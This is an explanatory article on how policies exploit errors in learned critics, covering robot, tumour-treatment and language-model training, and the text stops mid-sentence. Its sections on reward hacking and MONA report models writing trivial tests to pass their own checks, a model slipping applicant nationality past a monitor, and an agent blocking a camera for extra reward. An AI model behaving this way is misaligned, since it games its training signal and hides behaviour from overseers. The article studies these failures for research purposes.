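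The D4RL running tasks no longer separate methods well, since the best scores on several of them exceed the expert score of 100. The newer OGBench collection, which includes the humanoid maze and cube tasks, leaves more room for improvement. IQL's method of learning values remains in use, for example in *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), but its performance depends heavily on how the policy uses those values. On 30 OGBench tasks, Lin and colleagues found that IQL with its usual policy training succeeded 47.9 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 68.5 percent when they trained the policy only to imitate the data and used the critic to choose among its proposed actions at the moment of acting. Even a plain Q-learning critic, with no pessimism, performed well in this role.

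## How a policy exploits errors in its critic

A critic that works well for choosing among imitated actions can still ruin a policy it helps train. One way this happens is *critic exploitation*, in which the policy shifts toward actions that the critic overvalues. This shift raises the predicted value without raising the true return.

Methods such as DDPG adjust the policy by following the slope of Q̂(s, π(s)), the critic's estimate for the action that the policy chooses:

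slope of the estimate = slope of the true value + slope of the error

The learner has only the total, so it follows both parts alike.

Suppose the robot slides the hanger into a sleeve at speed v, and its true chance of success is 0.6 − 0.1(v − 2)², which is highest at v = 2. The critic's error is 0.2(v − 2).

| Speed | True chance of success | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
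| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A policy that starts at speed 1 improves until it reaches speed 2, where the true chance of success peaks. The critic's estimate is exactly right at speed 2, but its error increases with speed, so the policy keeps speeding up until speed 3, where the true chance falls as fast as the error rises. The predicted chance of success has then risen from 0.3 to 0.7, while the true chance is back at 0.5.

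### Objective or baseline

In this example, the policy maximises the critic's estimate. Other methods, such as advantage estimation with λ = 1, use the critic only as a *baseline*, subtracting its estimate V̂(s) from the full observed return G.

A policy cannot exploit a baseline. At the half-hung shirt, pushing is worth 0.7 and regripping 0.4. Let p be the probability of pushing. The standard update changes p in proportion to (G − V̂)/p after a push and −(G − V̂)/(1 − p) after a regrip. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

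p × (0.7 − V̂)/p − (1 − p) × (0.4 − V̂)/(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3

V̂ cancels out of the average update, so that update raises the probability of pushing by the same amount whether the critic's estimate is 0.55 or 5. But a bad baseline makes individual updates noisier. With p = 0.5 and returns of 0 or 1, they lie between −1.1 and 1.1 if V̂ is 0.55, and between −10 and 10 if V̂ is 5.

The cancellation holds only if the baseline does not depend on the action and the returns contain no estimates. When λ is below 1, the update also uses the critic's estimates for later states, so the policy can gain by steering toward states that the critic overvalues.

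### How far an error can move the policy

Many methods start from a policy trained by imitation, π_base, and penalise departures from it. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best compromise between this penalty and the critic's estimate is then an *exponential tilt*, where ∝ means "proportional to":

π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) × e^(βQ̂(s, a))

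A larger β gives the critic more influence. Suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely under π_base, but the critic overestimates one of them by 0.3. With β = 10, the tilt multiplies that action's odds by e³, or about 20, and gives it 95 percent of the probability, compared with 57 percent when β = 1.

The shift is harmless when the actions are equally good. If the overestimated action is 0.2 worse than the other, its estimate is still 0.1 higher, and with β = 10 the policy chooses it 73 percent of the time. With a correct critic, the policy would choose it 12 percent of the time.

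Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove a general version. If no estimate in a state is wrong by more than ε, the policy tilted by the learned critic and the policy tilted by the true values satisfy

KL divergence ≤ 2βε

total variation ≤ ½(e^(2βε) − 1)

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of actions. The exponential appears because errors in the critic multiply the odds between actions. If the critic overrates one action by ε and underrates another by ε, the odds of choosing the first over the second grow by a factor of e^(2βε), which is about 400 for ε = 0.3 and β = 10.

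The lemma gives only upper bounds, although Dong and colleagues describe the result as exponential amplification of critic errors. The second bound exceeds 1 once βε is above about 0.55, and is then uninformative because total variation can never exceed 1. In practice, β is hard to choose because a small value limits the harm from a bad critic but also the benefit from a good one, and the learner usually doesn't know which it has.

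### Searching through more candidates

A policy can also exploit a critic's errors without following its slopes, by generating many candidate actions and taking the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the candidates' true values and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of a candidate's estimated lead over the average candidate is then real, as in Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse. The highest of 1,000 estimates is on average 4.58 above the mean, of which 2.29 is real and 2.29 is error. With a perfect critic, the chosen candidate's true value would on average be 3.24 above the mean.

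With errors like these, a wider search still helps. It may not help if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. As a simple case, suppose the critic is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000 and overestimates the other by 10. The table compares the two kinds of error.

| Candidates | Normal errors: predicted gain | Normal errors: real gain | Rare large errors: predicted gain | Rare large errors: real gain |
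|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.69 | 1.37 |

A search through 100 candidates rarely includes one that the critic overestimates, but a search through 1,000 includes at least one 63 percent of the time. When it does, the search selects an overestimated candidate regardless of its true value. Widening the search from 100 to 1,000 candidates therefore lowers the real gain from 2.27 to 1.37, while the predicted gain more than doubles. If wider searches kept finding larger errors, selection would eventually depend on the error alone, and the real gain would shrink toward zero. A critic's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will guide a wide search.

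### Robot policies that overused their critics

In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies that build each action from random noise in several small steps. For each stored situation, the policy generates a group of actions, the critic scores them, and training makes the actions with above-average scores more likely. The robot doesn't have to carry out any of these actions, so training needs much less experience. On two simulated tasks, a similar method that relied on fresh attempts took about ten times as long to reach the same success rates. But for most of the generated actions, the critic's score is the only evidence of how good they are.

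The robot received a reward of −1 for every step until it finished a task. The basic method soon learned to finish faster, but its success rate fluctuated on one task and levelled off on another. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the policy over-exploiting the critic.

The reward itself may be part of the cause. Suppose a careful policy always succeeds in 200 steps, while a hasty one succeeds in 100 steps nine times in ten and otherwise fails by reaching the 400-step limit. The hasty policy averages 130 steps, so it has the higher return even though it fails more often, and a perfect critic would also assign it a higher value.

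A second experiment isolates the critic's effect better. The robot had to fit a square nut onto a peg, and Patil and colleagues varied whether the actor and the critic received exact positions or camera images. The policy trained well whenever the critic received exact positions, even if the actor had only images. When the critic received images, training failed whichever input the actor received. The actor could evidently learn from images, so the problem was the critic. They suggest that image-based critics are less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. The comparison does not rule out that the image-based critic gave too little useful guidance.

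They tested three changes:

- **Imitating successes.** The policy also learns to copy actions from its own successful attempts. This helped when the critic received exact positions but was not enough with images.
- **Conservative advantages.** Several critics score each action relative to the group average, and the policy changes only if they all agree on whether the action is better or worse than average. It then uses the score closest to zero. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 count as 0.1, while scores of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 count as 0. This stabilised training with images and greatly reduced the drop in performance that often follows the switch from imitation to reinforcement learning.
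- **Averaged targets.** The critic's target uses the average estimate over several next actions instead of one. This improved image-based critics only modestly.

Conservative advantages filter out errors on which the critics disagree, but they don't protect against errors the critics share, which can occur when the critics are trained on the same images.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar kind of policy only to imitate the data. They used the critic only to steer each action while the policy was generating it. The obvious way to steer, following the critic's gradient at the unfinished action, can push the action in any direction, because the action is still partly noise and the critic was trained only on finished ones.

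On 20 simulated tasks, the obvious method produced finished actions with higher estimates than any other slope-based method the researchers compared, but the robot performed poorly. The researchers' own method predicts in one step which finished action an unfinished one will become, and takes the slope at that predicted action. Its actions had lower estimates but worked better. It also beat the obvious method on four of five harder environments, losing only on the easiest.

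### A cure that fine-tuning destroyed

In most tasks nobody knows how well a policy could do, which makes it hard to recognise a bad result. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, avoided this problem by simulating a tumour for which they could design a good treatment by hand. The drug is toxic and kills only sensitive cells, which compete with cells that resist it. Their controller gives no drug until competition has reduced the resistant cells below 100,000, then gives full doses, then a quarter of the maximum dose. A cure requires 200 consecutive days with the tumour below 5 percent of the largest size it could sustain and with resistant cells in the minority.

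A network that imitated 500 of these treatments cured the tumour in all 30 test runs. Dimitrov and Spigler then fine-tuned it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains the policy to raise the critic's estimate and adds a bonus for varied actions. Within 1,000 updates, the cure rate fell from 100 percent to 0. The same thing happened at all five bonus levels they tried, when they used TD3 instead of SAC, and when they added a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. In the run they examined, the failed policy gave a low dose from the first day, which held the sensitive cells at about 30 percent of the maximum tumour size for all 700 days and never cured the tumour.

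To test whether the critic was responsible, they compared its estimates for the controller's dose and the failed policy's dose at each state of a successful treatment. The estimate was higher for the failed policy's dose in 96 percent of states, and in about 95 percent when they repeated the test from ten other starting conditions. The gap was widest in the last phase, when the dose has to be precise.

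Dimitrov and Spigler say that this is consistent with the critic causing the collapse but does not prove it. The ranking may not even be an error, because a Q value is the expected return if the current policy takes over after the action. If the failed policy takes over after one correct dose, the cure may never come, and the failed policy's own dose could have the higher value. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns as the collapse began would give better evidence.

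The speed of the collapse also suggests a simpler cause, an untrained critic. In the phone experiments by Beechey and colleagues, a randomly initialised critic ruined the policy at once, and training the critic first prevented this. None of the remedies in the tumour study involved training the critic first.

### Limiting the damage

Conservative methods such as CQL lower the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions. Another approach leaves the critic unchanged and restricts the policy, for example with a *trust region*, which limits how far the policy may move from a reference policy.

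A steep enough slope in the critic can outweigh a penalty, which may be why the imitation penalty did not help in the tumour study, even at its strongest setting. A limit is stricter. Dong and colleagues set a maximum KL divergence from the imitated policy and measure the actual divergence throughout training. They constrain the policy more strongly when the divergence is above the maximum and less strongly when it is below.

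On a task where a simulated arm moves a can, the success rates of two methods with a fixed strength fell from over 80 percent to almost zero, while the adaptive method remained stable. The fixed methods' training loss rose above 10²⁰, so numerical divergence probably caused much of the drop, and the experiment does not measure the effect of critic errors alone. In offline learning on 50 OGBench tasks, the adaptive method succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the best alternative.

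A trust region limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction, so within the limit the policy still follows the critic's errors as well as its accurate estimates. Dong and colleagues also found that the best limit depends on the task, so someone has to tune it.

Sampling candidates from an imitation policy limits exploitation in a different way, because picking one of N proposals can raise the probability of any action at most N-fold. If the imitation policy proposes a particular harmful action once in 1,000 times, selection by the critic's scores can lead to that action in at most 0.8 percent of cases with N = 8, as in the shirt robot, but in up to 63 percent with N = 1,000. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, picking the best of 16 actions worked slightly better than their steering method and picking the best of four worked worse, though both needed far more computation than steering.

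New real outcomes can correct the critic. In the example with rare large errors, trying the winning candidate once would expose an overestimate of 10. The policy may then move on to the next overestimated action, though, so new outcomes have to arrive faster than the policy finds new errors. Patil and colleagues' robots and the tumour policy both kept collecting experience during training, and this did not prevent the problem. Outside a simulator, trying an overestimated action can also tear a shirt or harm a patient.

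### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

New outcomes correct a critic only if the reward measures what the designers want. Suppose a camera gives the robot a reward of 1 when it detects a shirt on the rod, and the robot learns to drape the shirt over the rod without a hanger. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 1 and the robot receives 1, so the recorded outcome matches the prediction. But if the critic predicts 1 for a pull that tears the shirt, the robot receives 0, which exposes the error.

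The draped shirt is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. More data and a better critic do not prevent it, and may help the policy do it more reliably.

A wrong reward can produce the same rise and fall as in the speed example. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They used small simulated tasks, such as grids and branching trees, and optimised substitute rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. The true return fell after optimisation of the substitute passed a certain strength in only 19.3 percent of the experiments.

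*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a common mathematical treatment of wrong rewards and wrong models of how the world responds to actions. In a *value inversion*, two ways of calculating a policy's expected return rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, a simulator may rate policy A above B when B is really better. The theorem says that an inversion must exist if three conditions hold:

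1. Neither calculation gives every policy the same value.
2. The two calculations do not rank all policies identically.
3. The available policies include every sufficiently small adjustment of at least one policy.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises one value and lowers the other, the policies before and after it are an inverted pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two values always rise and fall together, and the paper proves that they then rank all policies the same way. This result holds for tasks with finitely many states and actions.

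The theorem does not directly cover a learned critic, whose outputs need not be the correct values for any consistent task. It also doesn't establish how large the inversion is or whether training would find it. The paper therefore adds a bound for models with rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones. If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most 1 + 1/√δ, one policy's value cannot exceed another's by more than 1 in the model and fall below it by more than 1 in reality. With δ = 0.01, this guarantee holds for horizons up to 11 steps. For γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, it requires δ to be at most about 0.0001.

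### Replacing learned foresight with an overseer's forecast

Some reward hacks take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds them because it passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop passing them back. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and the change is in what each action tries to maximise:

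ordinary learning: reward now + value of what follows

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is a forecast by the overseer, who may be a person or another model, of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but only where the overseer expects that foresight to help.

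Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests did not depend on how thorough they were. With ordinary learning, the model wrote trivial tests that almost any code would pass, so its reward was high but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, its reward was lower and its code was better.
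- **Judging loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary learning, the model hinted at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
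- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the episode. With ordinary learning, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the released data for a neural-network version of the box task. The agent hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time with ordinary learning. It never did so with MONA, and it showed the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time.

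The benefit depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish each decision and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would pick up the applicant's nationality. A critic trained on returns would cause the same problem if it supplied the approval, because it also learns from outcomes.

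In practice, an overseer may have to be a learned model. Heath trained classifiers to recognise intended and hacked behaviour and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best version never hacked the reward, but it did what was intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

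MONA replaces the critic's long-range errors in the training signal with the overseer's errors. An action that only looks promising still earns approval, so the agent has an incentive to make its actions look promising. Hacks that take a single step also remain possible. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand earn no approval, which may reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

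### Would a capable agent look for its critic's errors?

Writers on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, disagree about how serious critic exploitation will be in very capable agents. Their standard example is an agent trained to make diamonds. Its value function works in ordinary situations but rates a certain fake as highly as a real diamond. The fake is far easier to make, and the agent never encountered it in training. The dispute is over whether the agent will end up making fakes.

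Those who expect agents to find plans that only appear good point out that planning searches for whatever scores highest. The search therefore passes over plans that are scored too low and favors those scored too high, and the best planners are the most likely to exploit large overestimates. Training can remove the loopholes that the agent finds during training, but a new environment brings new ones. An agent can also think of options unlike anything it has experienced, as when a person who cares about saving lives considers preserving brains for later simulation. Restricting the search enough to miss every loophole would also make the agent much less useful.

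The other side replies that the agent's goal is diamonds, not a high score. Its value function shaped its habits by rating what it did, which never included looking for errors in that function. Making fakes takes different steps from making diamonds, so the agent has no reason to take those steps. Someone who wants a million dollars does not plan to falsely believe they have it. An agent that considers plans similar to those that worked before will also mostly consider plans that its value function rates accurately. Similarly, if a flawed face detector picks the best of 10,000 images from a generator trained on faces, the image it picks will probably still be a face.

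The first side answers that the agent would not be fooling itself, because if the fake counts as a diamond under its values, making fakes is a success by its own standard.

Both sides agree that an agent is optimising its value function if it explicitly searches for the plan with the highest estimate, but they disagree about whether capable agents will work that way. The argument from face images relies on the same N-fold limit on sampling, and it holds only while misleading candidates are much rarer than one in N.

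The robot experiments are evidence against one part of the optimistic case, the claim that feedback concerns only what the agent has done. In OGPO, the critic rates untried actions, and training moves the policy toward the ones it rates highly. The policy can therefore come to exploit the critic's errors without having any goal of finding them. But these policies do not make plans or reason about their own values, so the experiments do not show what an agent that does both would choose.

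## Critics in language model training

Reinforcement learning has the same parts for a language model as for a robot. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action adds one *token*, which is a word or part of a word. For mathematics and programming, a checker usually scores the finished response 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. All earlier rewards are 0 and there is no discounting, so the value of a partial response, or *prefix*, is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

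The critic is typically a second copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next token. Adding a given token always produces the same new text, so a token's advantage is the change in value it causes. The same holds for a whole step of reasoning. If the model completes a half-finished proof correctly 60 percent of the time, and the next line contains a mistake that cuts this to 10 percent, that line has an advantage of −0.5.

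A language model can resume from any earlier point in its text, whereas a robot cannot undo some physical actions, such as tearing a shirt. Researchers can therefore measure a prefix's value directly by sampling many continuations and counting how many succeed.

### An early test of the critic

In *VinePPO* (2025, first released in 2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues checked the accuracy of the value estimates from critics trained by PPO. They trained their largest model, DeepSeekMath 7B, to solve competition problems. At each step of its reasoning, they sampled 256 continuations and treated the share that succeeded as the true value. That share has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

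Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 percent during training. It often gave high values to poor prefixes and low values to promising ones. For most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though its explained variance, a standard measure of a critic's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Its errors also grew toward the end of a response. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

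VinePPO replaces the critic with the average outcome of nine fresh continuations from each step. These averages were correct 70 to 90 percent of the time, which is surprisingly often for nine samples. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by 0.056, which is too far to count as correct. Most steps must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where a few samples are enough.

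VinePPO's sampling made each round of training up to twice as slow for the 7B model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1B model. It still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and about a third for the smaller one. Both models are small and now old, so these results describe how one training recipe performed in 2024. Later recipes have changed several parts of it.

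### Why group methods dropped the critic

Many developers had already stopped training critics. The main alternative is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward does the critic's job:

advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

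If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two reasons for leaving out the critic. Researchers had no established way to turn a language model into a good critic, and omitting the critic saves the memory that another copy of the model would need. Kazemnejad and colleagues put that memory at 112 GB for a 7B model, including memory for the optimiser.

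Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so individual steps no longer get their own credit. A response with 20 correct steps followed by a mistake gets an advantage of −0.58 on every token, so the update makes the correct steps less likely too. This averages out if correct steps occur more often in correct responses, but only over many samples.

The method also needs several responses to every prompt, and training has to wait for the slowest. The baseline is still noisy. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) calculate in *Le Critique* that, for a prompt the model solves half the time, the average reward of the other seven responses in a group of eight has a standard error of 0.19. Doubling the group to 16 reduces the error only to 0.13.

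### Whether the final reward reaches the first token

A critic can give each token its own advantage, but λ determines how much of that advantage comes from the observed reward. For a token followed by n more, the advantage estimate of Schulman and colleagues weights the final reward R by λⁿ, and the rest of the estimate comes from the critic's outputs.

| λ | Weight of R, 100 tokens later | 1,000 tokens later | 8,000 tokens later |
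|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Values of 0.95 and 0.99 for λ are common in robotics. But in a 1,000-token response, λ = 0.99 makes the first token's advantage depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates. If the critic ranks next steps barely better than chance, that advantage is mostly noise. With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise without biasing the update.

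The same λ often sets the critic's training target too, and the critic then learns largely from its own earlier outputs. VC-PPO, a 2025 method, sets the critic's λ to 1, so the critic's target at every token is the final reward. The policy can still use a lower λ to reduce noise.

One fixed λ still treats short and long responses very differently. VAPO, another recipe from 2025, makes the policy's λ depend on the response's length L:

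λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The reward's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of the response's length. With α = 0.4, λ is 0.975 for 100 tokens and 0.99975 for 10,000. The weight is about 0.08 in both cases.

Small differences in λ near 1 can matter. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which leaves the reward 40 percent of its weight after 8,192 tokens. The lower value clearly improved results on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. An experiment that tests only 0.95 and 1, as DeepSeek's published comparison did, misses values just below 1 and can make critics look worse than they are.

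### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, combined several such fixes into a recipe called BPCO. They started with a standard PPO program and changed one part at a time. They tested on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5B model could already solve, so a sound recipe should bring the reward close to 100 percent. They also tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, to detect overfitting.

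Qi and colleagues first changed how the policy is updated. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A variant called DPPO limits the change in probability itself. With λ = 1, the reward collapsed under PPO and stayed stable under DPPO. Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable because the critic's errors entered the policy's updates. They kept this setting as a stress test for the changes to the critic.

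They then bounded the critic's predictions. The usual final layer can output any number, so it may predict a success probability of 3. For rewards between 0 and 1, BPCO converts the layer's output z into

V = ½ + arctan(z)/π

An output of 0 becomes 0.5 and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. The extreme values disappeared, and the training reward approached 1. Beechey and colleagues had linked out-of-range predictions to the collapse of their phone agent.

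Next, the critic's targets became the observed outcomes, as in VC-PPO, while the policy kept λ = 0.99. Training became faster and steadier.

The fourth change was to use advantages without normalising them. Many programs subtract the batch average from every advantage and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the model solves 99 percent of its problems and the critic estimates 0.99 each time. A success then has an advantage of 0.01 and a failure has one of −0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about 0.1 and −10, so the updates stay large when there is little left to learn. Subtracting the average can also make a small positive advantage negative. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and the AIME score was better.

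Qi and colleagues also gave the critic the reference answer to each problem, which the policy never receives. The training reward rose faster, but the AIME score peaked earlier and then fell, a sign of overfitting to the small data set. They then compared three settings for the policy's λ without giving the critic the reference answers. Training reward rose fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but the AIME score declined markedly. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise between learning speed and AIME performance.

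BPCO was then compared with two alternatives on larger tasks. The group method sampled 16 responses per prompt and did not divide by the standard deviation. The earlier critic recipe already had separate and length-adaptive λ values, so it differed from BPCO only in its unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. All three used DPPO and the same total number of responses.

| Model and training data | BPCO against the group method | BPCO against the earlier critic recipe |
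|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, 40,300 mathematics problems | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 17,000 mathematics problems | About equal | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same problems | Better | Better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended prompts that a model grades against a rubric | Faster, similar in the end | Faster, slightly better in the end |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the earlier recipe stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps. Qi and colleagues also undid the changes one at a time in the 1.5B run. Removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the AIME score, while restoring normalisation did little harm. Reference answers helped on this larger set. On the open-ended prompts, giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

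These comparisons are good evidence that the changes to the critic help, but weaker evidence that assigning credit to individual steps works better than using group averages. With a budget of 1,024 responses, BPCO can train on 1,024 different prompts, while a group method that samples 16 responses per prompt can train on only 64. Some of BPCO's lead may come from this greater variety of prompts. Comparing methods at equal numbers of responses also ignores the compute needed to run and train the critic.

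### Critics that reason before they predict

The critic in BPCO must still produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this is too little computation. Judging whether a partial solution will succeed can require many dependent steps, and a network of fixed depth can perform only a limited number of them in one pass. They cite complexity theory results suggesting that some value functions are too complex for any fixed-depth network of practical size to compute in one pass.

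In one test, critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained to predict the success of one fixed 8B model. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

Their alternative, a *generative critic*, writes out its reasoning about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model it is judging and that model's recent success rate, since a value depends on who will finish the solution. GPT-5 supplied examples of the reasoning, but its own value estimates were poor because it did not know the model's abilities well enough. The critic then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

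1 − (outcome − estimate)²

This reward is highest on average when the score matches the prefix's actual chance of success. If a prefix succeeds 60 percent of the time, a score of 6 gets an average reward of 0.76, while a score of 10 gets 0.60.

The generative critics improved with size and varied less between runs. On familiar problems, the mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the one-pass critic. The typical error of the better critic is therefore still about 0.23. The gap was wider on unfamiliar material: on graduate-level science questions, the errors were 0.030 and 0.058. Shan and colleagues also measured how often each critic picked the best next segment:

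| Number of candidates | Chance | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Policies trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. Almost all of the gain came from two of the tests. The lead was still growing when training ended, but each round took about 2.1 times as much computation as a round of PPO.

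### Critics with privileged information

Reference answers are one kind of *privileged information*, which the critic receives and the policy does not. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, to avoid biasing the policy's updates, this information must be independent of the token that the critic is helping to score, given the text so far. The critic can therefore receive a reference solution, or other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but not later parts of the response being scored or that response's reward. A critic that received that reward could predict it perfectly, which would make every advantage 0, so the policy would never change.

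Researchers trained 4B models using critics with privileged information. They set λ = 1, so this information could help only by reducing noise. In Sudoku, where the model fills one cell per turn, the critic received the solved grid. In a task about predicting a program's inputs and outputs, it received the three other responses in the group and their rewards. Critics with privileged information led to better policies than ordinary critics on every task, and to better policies than the group average on every task where the researchers tested it.

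The gain was largest in Sudoku, where a critic without the solution has to solve much of the puzzle to determine whether a partly filled grid can still be completed. An ordinary critic did clearly worse there than the group average.

To limit the harm from a poorly trained critic, Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a mixture called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other responses + ρ × critic's estimate

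The weight ρ on the critic's estimate starts at 0 and then follows the mixture that best predicted rewards in earlier batches. With ρ = 0.5, a group average of 0.25 and a critic's estimate of 0.65 give a baseline of 0.45. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and fell short on Sudoku, though by much less than the ordinary critic. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that relying on a poor critic from the start slowed the ordinary version's later progress, and that TETHER reduces this damage by starting from the group average. Each result averages only two or three runs. The group-average method also used less computation because it trained no critic.

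### Tracking changes in value

A critic's estimate can be roughly right for a whole response and still miss the step where the response went wrong. In one example from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a false claim about an equation's solutions cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the PPO critic's estimate rose by 4. Across many responses, the critic's estimate moved in the right direction 50 percent of the time early in training and 46 percent at the end.

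Their method builds each estimate from the one before. By Bayes' rule, a new token changes the odds of success as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

Suppose a prefix has even odds of success, and the next token is twice as common in continuations that succeed as in those that fail. The odds become 2 to 1, a value of 0.67. If the following token is four times as common in continuations that fail, the odds drop to 1 to 2, a value of 0.33. Each token multiplies the odds, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic and needs no extra responses.

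With eight responses per prompt, these were the average scores on seven mathematics tests, in percent:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

TPPO's gains are much larger than one would expect from the improvement in tracking. When Wang and colleagues trained critics for a fixed policy, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The gap widened to between 4 and 7 points when the policy was also training, but TPPO's critic still missed many of the changes.

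Part of TPPO's gain over PPO may come from bounding the value estimates. With λ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantage R − V can have the wrong sign only if V is below 0 or above 1. TPPO's estimates always stay between 0 and 1, and its advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. A critic with bounded outputs but no running sum did better than plain PPO but worse than TPPO.

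The baselines in this field are also fragile. In these tests, VAPO, which introduced length-adaptive λ, scored 32.0 percent on the 4B model, below plain PPO.

### Choosing where to sample

VinePPO runs the same number of continuations from every step, including steps whose value is already clear. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) keeps a critic and uses continuations to correct it. It trains agents that search documents or code over many turns. When the record of a task grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary, and FOCUS can restart the agent from each of these points.

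FOCUS combines the critic's estimate with the average result of n continuations:

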